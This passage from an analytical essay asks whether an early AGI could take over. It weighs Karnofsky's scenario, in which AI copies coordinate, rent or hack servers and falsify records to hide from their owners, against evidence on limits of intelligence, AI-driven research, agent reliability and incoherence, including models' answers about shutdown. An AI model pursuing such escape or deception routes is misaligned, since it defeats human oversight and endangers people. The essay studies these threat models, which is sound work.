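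The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky took them from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much compute human-level AI would need, based on comparisons with the brain. He assumed that running the system would take about a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and that training it would take about ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036. He says that the report's central assumptions would produce even more copies, though at a later date. More efficient training would mean fewer copies at the start, unless the compute needed to run each copy fell as well. If people found a way to train a human-level system with a thousandth of the compute and each copy took as much to run as before, the developer could run about 320,000 copies for a year, which is comparable to the workforce of a large company but far smaller than that of a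 major country.

The number of copies also depends on how long training takes. If training took three months, the same machines could run nearly 1.3 billion copies at once for the next three months.

The calculation shows that a developer might own a very large workforce soon after its first success. To argue that this workforce could defeat humanity, Karnofsky also has to assume that the copies would coordinate against people, keep access to the hardware, and be reliable enough to carry out a long plan.

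Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate, since his question is what would happen if they did unite. This is a demanding assumption, because if each of 320 million copies had only a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away, people would still get about 320 warnings. Karnofsky expects some warnings too, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. He also rejects the idea that rival companies' AIs would keep one another in check, arguing that the total strength of AIs against the total strength of humans is what matters. His argument holds only if the AIs have more in common with one another than with the people they serve.

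People own the servers that AIs run on and can turn them off. In the Cold Takes essay, the AIs get around this by acquiring a headquarters. They might get people to rent servers for them through payment, deception or blackmail, or break into a company's systems and falsify the records so that staff think the servers are doing the company's work. From there they could make money, recruit more allies and build weapons. Running only a few copies might not prevent this, because one escaped system could copy itself onto rented machines. Karnofsky describes a world with many computers and few AIs using a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Such an escape seems easier to imagine now than in 2022, given how good GPT-6 Astra is at building software attacks. But breaking into a server is much easier than keeping control of it for months while its owners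 look for the intruder.

The essay discusses reliability least. Copies of one model share its weaknesses as well as its strengths, so many may make the same mistake. A human organisation of that size would contain people who notice different things.

### The limits of intelligence

Another objection to the all-powerful picture is that no intelligence could perform some of the feats people expect of a superintelligence. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, developed this objection in response to a 2008 passage by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

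titotal argues that this is wrong or at least misleading, because the video lacks the necessary data. A central fact about gravity is that all masses attract one another, and a webcam cannot detect this between everyday objects. Take two 100-gram apples floating in space with their centres 10 centimetres apart. In the first second, each would move about a third of a billionth of a metre towards the other, roughly the width of an atom. The video shows that things fall, which fits countless theories, and more thought about the same three frames won't reveal which of them is true.

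Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that he claimed only that the machine would think of the theory. But even a mind that can list every possible theory has to find out which one describes the world before it can carry out a plan that depends on the answer.

Some problems are also too large for any computer, even when all the data are available. In quantum mechanics, an exact description of a group of particles needs a number for every combination of their states. If each particle has two states, 10 particles need 2^10 numbers, or 1,024, and each added particle doubles the total. At 266 particles the total is about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a single protein has thousands of atoms. Physicists use approximations instead, which are often very good. But nobody can be sure in advance that an approximation is good enough for a new case, so they have to check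 it in a laboratory.

The need to experiment is the most practical of these limits. In Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of a takeover, an AI designs proteins that assemble into tiny factories when someone mixes them in a beaker. titotal doubts that anyone could model the proteins accurately enough to succeed without much trial and error, which takes time, uses laboratories and suppliers, and produces failures that people may notice. An AI that had to work this way might still succeed, but it would resemble a secret weapons programme more than an all-powerful being, and intelligence agencies have some experience of finding such programmes.

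Genewein and colleagues take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, but agree that a superintelligence need not be omnipotent. They are not certain that it could cure ageing, upload human brains or rearrange matter with nanobots.

The reply is that an attacker only has to be better than the defenders, not omnipotent, and it can choose its plan. No computer can examine every chess position, yet a chess program on a phone will beat the world champion. Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to argue that we can be confident about who will win without knowing the moves. Similarly, an AI that could not predict how a new protein folds would avoid plans that depended on it. It could instead break into computers, where an experiment takes seconds, or use weapons that people have already built and tested. Most of Karnofsky's scenario consists of renting property, trading, hiring and lying, all of which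 people have done without solving the equations of quantum mechanics.

I find no answer in titotal's examples to that kind of plan.

They apply mainly to plans that need new physics, materials or biology, which also tend to be the fastest and most decisive.

The comparison with chess is weak in one respect: chess players start with equal forces and cannot change the rules, whereas humanity would start with control of the power stations, the armies and the off switches, and could pass new laws during the conflict. Humanity would probably also have other AIs on its side, perhaps only a few months less advanced than the attacking AGI. How much the attacker could do would depend on how far ahead it was of all of them combined, and so on the third step of the argument, that rivals cannot catch up.

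### Whether AI research has begun to sustain itself

A fast takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research, and people have begun to measure this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that write and edit entire files. The company warns that full self-improvement, in which systems build their own successors, might raise the risk of people losing control.

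Cunningham and eight other economists ask whether this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power do not grow. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires less than an intelligence explosion, which they define as ability becoming infinite in a finite time.

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

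return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which AI algorithms become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Past models suggest a value of about 6.5 for the last quantity, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 of an index point. The condition is then met if one more index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that level, each one-point gain leads to enough research to produce another, so the process sustains itself.

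They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, a one-point gain would lead to a little over half a point more, which would lead to about a third of a point, and so on until the effect died away. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research nearly twelve times as productive over the same 16 points.

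Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from people judging their own work, and it covers only their labour, which is just one of the things research needs. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point over 16 points. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each further point has probably been rising.

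The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list other figures for the growth of algorithmic efficiency, from 2.5 times a year for the initial training of the largest models to 10 times a year for the whole process. With their other numbers unchanged, 2.5 would raise the threshold to about 18%, and 10 would lower it to about 7%, which is below their estimate of the actual effect. Their conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it could change with this one input, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

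More direct tests show that AI agents can contribute to research, but mostly in small ways. METR based one test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speedup. It estimated that a further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each for computing and other costs. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. It quickly clears the low branches, but it is unclear how much fruit is left within its reach.

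The companies' own figures look more dramatic. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' choices in AI research with people's, Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time, against 50% for the 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. More code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries, and the growing share of computing reflects what OpenAI expects from AI coding as well as what it has achieved so far. Still, the results all suggest that AI is becoming more useful for AI research.

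Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If ideas become easy to generate while experiments still need a lot of computing power, researchers will end up with a long queue of untested ideas. The gains from improving one part of the process can also be limited. If two necessary processes each used half of the computing power, and AI improved one until it needed no computing power, the total would fall by half and then stop falling until somebody improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts.

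They also think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks with answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than across everything people do. A system that improved quickly in those fields alone could become extremely good at finding software flaws without becoming much better at running a company or persuading a government. Such a system would satisfy part of the argument's fourth step, since hacking is a way to get money and hardware, but it would fall short of Good's machine, which surpasses people at everything.

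Forecasts of a large acceleration vary widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That could happen without the growth of effective compute tripling if the successor were only slightly better. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), say that the evidence for bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

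## Uneven ability: strong at some tasks, unreliable at others

To take over, an AI would have to succeed at many different tasks, such as getting money and servers, hiding from their owners and surviving a human counter-attack. People who picture an early AGI as all-powerful assume it would be good at all of them. But titotal points out that any intelligence has limits, and argues that the first AGI in particular will be a buggy mess.

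### The argument from flaws

1. Every person has mental flaws and every complex program has bugs, so people should expect an AGI to have them too.
2. Developers find and remove the flaws that spoil a system's work in the field they built it for. Flaws in other fields survive.
3. Nobody builds or tests an AGI to conquer the world.
4. Conquest is extremely hard and requires great ability in many fields at once.
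5. So an early AGI will be bad at conquest, even if it is brilliant at its job.

titotal's example is Bobby Fischer, the chess champion, whose wild conspiracy theories did nothing to weaken his chess. In a thought experiment, engineers copy the mind of a bricklayer into a computer. He believes that the earth is flat, and he drinks and gambles. The copy can attempt any task a person can, so on a low definition it is an AGI, and a million copies of it could transform the building trade. But if it tried to seize the world, its false beliefs and poor self-control would probably defeat it.

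The first premise is almost certainly true, but it proves little by itself, since a chess program can have bugs and still beat everyone. The argument depends mainly on the second and third premises, which concern where the flaws will be. titotal adds that an AI could not remove all its own flaws, because it would be using a flawed mind to look for them. A machine that was certain the earth was flat would respond to contrary evidence by inventing more and more elaborate conspiracies. This reasoning is convincing for beliefs held with complete certainty, but most mistakes don't involve such certainty. A programmer whose program crashes will learn that he made a mistake, whatever else he believes.

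*The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Lee, 2024) gives another reason to expect uneven ability. Developers can reliably improve only what they can evaluate. They can test an engineering design fairly quickly, but to grade a long-term strategy they must let the system make its decision and wait years to see whether its goals have advanced. Evolution could select people for good strategy over hundreds of thousands of years. It selected much less for engineering ability, because someone had to invent the spear only once and everyone else could copy it. A brain with tens of billions of neurons struggles to add 3,141,593 and 2,718,282, and Lee suggests that people may be almost as inefficient at engineering without knowing it. A machine could then overtake them at engineering long before it matched their judgement.

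In a reply to Lee's post, Seth Herd objected that people learn most of their judgement from other people's successes and failures, which a machine can also read about. Lee answered that such stories are a biased sample, because people pass on the surprising ones and bend them to fit their beliefs. Plenty of people know a lot of history and still judge new situations badly.

Lee thinks a bad strategist could still be dangerous. If it could engineer machines that copied themselves, it might need hardly any strategy. It might also build a successor that was a much better strategist but, because of the first system's poor judgment, had the wrong goals. Lee does expect that weakness at strategy would make attempts to control a system, as opposed to giving it the right values, more likely to work.

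### Whether ordinary work would teach conquest

Companies will want an AGI to plan strategy, persuade people, run large organisations, find security holes and develop new technology, even though they may not train it for conquest. Some of titotal's critics argue that a system able to run a multinational corporation would already have many of the skills it needed to seize power. titotal accepts that an AI trained in many fields would be far more likely to succeed at a takeover than one trained only on mathematical problems. But any training leaves gaps. A system that had learned by watching experts use computers could read every manual on backflips and still fall over the first time it tried one in a physical body. There is also no training data for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, so the system would have to do parts of it without practice.

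The critics are right about hacking. Developers test their models on software attacks, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score at building them shows that developers have not neglected this field. An AI has probably had the least practice at slower, more social skills, such as deceiving many people for months while they talk to one another.

Another objection is that the abilities of general models tend to rise together. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, whereas a person tends to improve at one or a few things in a year. Training for office work might therefore also improve abilities that nobody meant to train. titotal replies that specialists usually beat generalists. The winner of a triathlon is rarely the best swimmer, cyclist or runner, and would lose to a relay team of specialists in the three sports. Similarly, the best AI systems might be teams of specialised programs under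 a manager program. The manager would not need to be very clever, and people could replace it if it rebelled. So far, the same language models have done mathematics, programming and office work, which counts against this forecast. But even if every ability improves, some may remain far behind others.

Some critics accept that the first AGI will be full of bugs, but argue that its developers will have removed most of them by the time a version works well enough to do anything serious. Go programs, for example, went from beating some good players to beating the best within months. titotal replies that fixing the bugs in one field doesn't guarantee fixing them in another, and that Go is a special case because a program can practise against itself at machine speed. Self-driving cars took far longer than people expected, partly because they have to cope with freak events on real roads. titotal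 expects most tasks in a takeover to be more like driving than Go, and expects flawed versions to attempt one long before any version could succeed.

An AGI might also know its own weaknesses. If it could not do a backflip, it would choose a plan without one, persuade somebody to train it, or wait until it had improved. But titotal thinks any plan involving many unpredictable people will include steps the system has never practised. Waiting is also risky, because people might discover the plan or a rival AI might overtake the system. It is also unclear how well an AI can recognise its own weaknesses and act on that knowledge, though an experiment in 2026 provided some evidence.

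### Good engineering, bad judgement

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a conference of that standard. It was given $3,000 of credit for using the model, extra credit for processors, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

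The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found the choices of data and experiments unprincipled and said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

Most of the failures came from poor judgement. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could check how much remained and Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use it. They also ignored strict limits on the paper's length.

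The agents also sent their drafts to other AI tools for review. In dozens of rounds, no review recommended acceptance, and the reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. They had been told about many of their mistakes and still failed to plan around them, which weakens the objection that an AGI would plan around its mistakes.

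Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The software that ran the model could also have caused the failures, although Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same ones when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. The standard was also high, since few trained scientists could write such a paper in six days. Companies have since released stronger models. Still, the agents' results closely match Lee's description of a good engineer with poor judgement.

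METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a related weakness in much earlier models. Newer agents adapted to their mistakes, whereas older ones had tended to repeat them. But the newer agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

### The average and the weakest ability

The AGI scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 are averages across a range of abilities, so they can hide a serious gap in one of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the underlying profile as "jagged", with high scores in fields that depend on knowledge and low scores in some more basic abilities. Reynolds notes in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) that many 2025 models scored zero on long-term memory storage and made up for it by taking in very long texts or looking things up.

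*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that rewards evenness, which it calls coherence. It replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that depend on a number p:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores. If p is 1, the result is the ordinary average, and the lower p is, the more the weakest abilities count. A system that scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth has an ordinary average of 82%, but if p is −1, its score is only 50%. The ordinary average is a reasonable guide if the system can choose its work, but the lower score is better for judging a plan that requires every ability, as titotal thinks a takeover would.

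GPT-5 came out in 2025, so the published scores are out of date. The tests also measure how well a system answers questions, and a system could do well on them without being able to manage a long project by itself.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR also tests AI models on longer tasks, mostly in software. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested later on a revised set, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

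In a 2025 paper, METR found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The ratio was nearly 11 for Opus 4.5 and at least 5 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.5 could complete half-hour tasks four times out of five, but not half-day tasks. The individual steps of a long plan need to be far more reliable than 95%, and METR had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at that level.

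Suppose that a plan has n steps, that each succeeds with probability p whatever happens on the others, and that one failure ruins the whole plan. The plan then succeeds with probability p^n:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that makes a mistake on one step in a hundred would probably fail at a 100-step plan and almost certainly fail at a 1,000-step one. If its developers cut that to one step in a thousand, it could carry out plans ten times as long with about the same chance of success. On a ten-step test, the same improvement would raise the success rate only from 90% to 99%, so people could easily underestimate how much it matters for longer plans.

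The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more of them. An agent then has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, counted in the minutes a skilled person would need. Its success rate falls in the way a radioactive substance decays:

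p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. Setting p to 80% gives t = h × log(0.8) / log(0.5), or about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one. For Opus 4.5 this predicts 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. For Mythos Preview it predicts at least 5 hours 9 minutes, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. Both systems were less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts.

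The choice of curve matters even more at higher success rates. If METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.5 held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about seven seconds or less. Ord's curve gives about four minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, and there is little reason to trust either curve that far from the data.

### Whether agents become steadier during a task

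In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant failure rate and accepted a new analysis in which the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task. That would make long plans more likely to succeed than the constant rate suggests.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show that the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its chance of getting through each hour is always 90% on an easy task and 10% on a hard one. It will succeed at half of the one-hour tasks, the average of 90% and 10%. At two hours, it will succeed at 81% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. The second hour appears much safer than the first only because most failures on hard tasks happen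 in the first hour. This agent's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also explain much of the gap that METR measured.

If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four should therefore be four times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which it was on average only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This could mean that doubling a task's length more than doubles its difficulty, because mistakes accumulate or because longer tasks are harder in other ways. It could also mean that repeated runs are not independent.

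Zhao tried to reduce the second problem by comparing runs that METR had started at different times. For all five of the strongest models in METR's first data release, the results were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. The evidence from the second release is weaker: when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed the effect. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. It gives good reason to doubt that agents become more reliable as they work, but only weak evidence that they become less reliable.

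An agent also tends to fail at the same tasks each time it is run. Zhao reports that Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, about 60% would have been. So at its 50% horizon, an agent probably nearly always completes some tasks and nearly always fails others.

### What error correction changes

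The formula p^n applies only if nobody repairs mistakes, but people often do. They can build airliners despite making frequent mistakes because they inspect and test their work. An agent could do the same. If it makes mistakes on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes before they do harm, only 0.1% of steps fail permanently. A 100-step plan then succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%.

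Copies of an agent could also check one another. Suppose that three copies each decide what to do at every step and follow the majority, and that each is wrong 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong at the same step is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%, and a 100-step plan succeeds 97% of the time. But if all three always make the same mistakes, voting does nothing and the figure remains 37%. If they share half of their mistakes, it is about 60%. The high agreement between repeated runs suggests that copies of one model share many of their mistakes. Combining different models might help, but they would all have to be willing to take part in the plan.

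Mistakes that recur on the same kind of task can be easier to avoid. A system might never fail at 99 kinds of step and always fail at the hundredth. Its overall success rate would be 99%, but any plan that didn't need the hundredth kind would always work. Such a weakness protects people only if the system can't find another way to reach its goal or doesn't know about the weakness, like the agents that kept to their failing research plans.

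The number of attempts matters too. A hacker who fails to break into one company's servers can try another's. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. An open attack on humanity would be much harder to repeat, because after a failure people could shut down the system and strengthen their defences.

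## Would an early AGI pursue one goal consistently?

A system can do each of its tasks well and still have no lasting aim of its own. To take over, it would have to keep the same aim for months, across many separate tasks and probably many copies of itself. In *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now at Anthropic, argued that people who make the usual case for fearing a takeover take this consistency for granted.

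Like Good's and Bostrom's, that case begins with machines that become far more intelligent than people. Its next premise is that these machines will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal their training gave them, so that a goal even slightly different from what people value leads to disaster.

Sohl-Dickstein argues that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be effective, because its aims could conflict with one another or change quickly. To be as effective as the argument requires, he says, it would also have to be "supercoherent", meaning more consistent in its behaviour than any person or institution. People are the most intelligent creatures known, yet they constantly undermine their own plans. When the language models of 2023 misbehaved, they usually did something ill-conceived, and a small change in the wording of the request could make them do something else.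 They were almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of their instructions. Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

Many people who worry about takeover reply that they never assumed supercoherence. Instrumental convergence requires only that a system hold a goal consistently enough to act on it, and governments have conquered their neighbours even while their ministers disagreed. If human levels of consistency are enough, an early AGI could be dangerous despite often acting inconsistently. But it is not obvious that it would reach even that level.

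### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory by asking 14 acquaintances for their judgements. All of them had a PhD or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, sorted the entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence.

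The people ranking intelligence were asked to judge what each entity was capable of, regardless of how well it used that capability. The people ranking coherence were asked one question phrased in three ways: how well "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function" (a function that scores every outcome by how desirable it is) explained the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". For machine-learning models, they were asked to consider behaviour in use, not during training.

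To avoid steering the answers, he did not tell the raters his hypothesis, showed each of them the list in a different random order, and asked nobody to rank both intelligence and coherence. When he averaged the rankings, higher intelligence went with lower coherence among living creatures, among organisations and among machine-learning models.

At the same estimated intelligence, the raters thought machine-learning models were far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and breed. But differences between whole groups probably mean little, since at least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual person simply because organisations are made of people.

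The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The trend was still larger than the error bars on the averages, but an average of six people's rankings is hard to interpret if they understood coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. He also notes that people may mistake a clever creature's plans for confusion because they cannot follow them. For example, crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, even if an observer would understand fewer of their actions.

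The result for organisations may come from how they were selected. Someone asked to name organisations will mostly think of prominent ones, and an organisation that is neither clever nor focused seldom becomes prominent. Cleverness and focus would therefore appear to trade off among prominent organisations even if they were unrelated in organisations generally. This selection effect is less likely to explain the result among animals.

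A trend that holds up to human level also may not continue beyond it. A sufficiently intelligent system might notice its own inconsistencies and correct them, as people perhaps do when they found an organisation with a mission. Sohl-Dickstein would treat it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together.

### Effective but inconsistent

His most important caveat concerns the product of the two qualities. An agent's effectiveness is roughly its ability multiplied by the share of that ability that it applies coherently. Suppose a modest system has an ability of 10 and applies 80% of it coherently, while a much abler one has an ability of 100 and applies only 30%:

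10 × 0.8 = 8

100 × 0.3 = 30

The more able system wastes most of its effort but is still nearly four times as effective as the less able one. The coherent share of effort would have to fall from 80% to 8% to cancel out a tenfold gain in ability. The survey can't show whether it falls that fast, because it ranks the entities without measuring how far apart they are.

Developers also have strong reasons to raise the product of capability and coherence. Their customers pay for finished work, so a model that starts a task very well but then drifts from it will lose to a steadier one. METR's time horizons have grown, which suggests that this product has risen on the tasks people assign, whether or not coherence alone has.

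The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a different objection in a comment on the 2023 post, arguing that inconsistency doesn't stop an agent from harming more consistent ones. People are far less consistent agents than amoebas, yet they kill huge numbers of amoebas by pouring bleach down a drain, mostly without giving them a thought. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, treats this comment as a sufficient refutation of the 2023 argument.

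It does refute the claim that an incoherent system can't be a mortal danger. But the comparison assumes an enormous difference in power, and an early AGI might have only a small advantage over people, or an advantage only in some fields. In a close contest, it could matter a great deal whether the system applied 30% or 80% of its ability to winning.

### Consistent error and scattered error

Three years after the survey, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team, which did the work in the summer of 2025 under a research fellowship programme at Anthropic. They ran each model many times on the same task and used a standard piece of statistics to divide its error into two parts:

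error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose a wall is 10 metres long. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 4. Both models have the same total error, which is squared bias plus variance.

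The main quantity in the paper is the share of error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Hägele and colleagues link high bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and high variance to the hot mess. They calculate error-incoherence for a set of questions by dividing the total variance by the total error. The model that always answers 12 has an error-incoherence of 0%, and the one that alternates has 100%.

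Multiple-choice answers are not lengths, so the team treated each answer as a set of probabilities over the options. Their main version of the formula is

average error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the right answer, f is the model's answer on one run, and f̄ is the geometric mean of its answers, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The term before the plus sign is the bias, and the term after it is the variance. The team also used the Brier score, which adds up squared differences between probabilities, and found the same general pattern.

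The Brier score is easier to work out by hand. Take a question with four options and three imaginary models:

| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong option every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| One of the four options at random | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| The right option 90% of the time, otherwise one particular wrong option | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

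The model that is usually right has the highest error-incoherence, well above the one that guesses blindly. The measure describes the kind of error that remains, regardless of how much there is.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, sampling at least 30 responses to each question. The tests included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions and 500 real software problems. The researchers also asked the models about safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off or having their goals changed. They used unit tests (small programs that each check one thing the code should do) to identify errors in the software problems.

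### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

As the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, their errors became more incoherent on every kind of task. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding in their blog post.

Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, the team split the runs on each question at the median amount of reasoning. For the software problems, they used the number of actions instead. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more scattered, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole effect. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes scattered errors, because a model may reason at length on runs that have already gone wrong.

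Models make more mistakes on complex tasks, but the share of those mistakes that are scattered need not rise. The finding is therefore not trivially obvious, though one commenter on the LessWrong critique thought it was. Suppose a model passes a certain unit test in a fraction p of its runs. Its bias² on that test is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p) and its total error is 1 − p, so its error-incoherence is p. If it never passes the test, its error-incoherence is zero. Very hard tasks could therefore have lowered error-incoherence. It rose even though the models failed more of the unit tests on longer tasks, which means that a larger share of their failures were on tests they sometimes passed.

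The evidence is weaker on the safety questions, which bear most directly on takeover. In one example, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between the two answers on almost every run. Hägele and colleagues chose that example because it was among the most variable in their data. Results on the multiple-choice safety questions were noisier than elsewhere, and the paper shows only the question sets with a noticeable trend. For questions without fixed options, the team converted the answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured how far apart they were. The spread usually grew with the length of reasoning, but these questions had no correct answer, so the team could not compare the spread with bias.

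A model that gives different answers about its own shutdown from one run to the next probably has no stable preference for survival. But a questionnaire may be a poor way to find out what a model would do.

### Larger models and pooled answers

Sohl-Dickstein's theory predicts that more capable models will be less coherent, but the results are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. Their errors became less incoherent on the easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the team describes the latter trend as noisy. When they repeated the test on two other model families, error-incoherence on the hardest questions rose with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence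 better than model size did.

Their clearest result on network size comes from an artificial task. They wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional mathematical bowl, which is much steeper in some directions than others. They then trained networks of between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step, and let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from 4,096 different starting points. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster. The team thinks the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

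This experiment has little bearing on rival goals. The program that the networks imitated always headed for the correct point, so its example could not have taught them to seek another. The variance also differs in kind from that in the other experiments, because it is between end points reached from different starting points. The networks always chose their most probable output, so two runs from the same starting point would have been identical.

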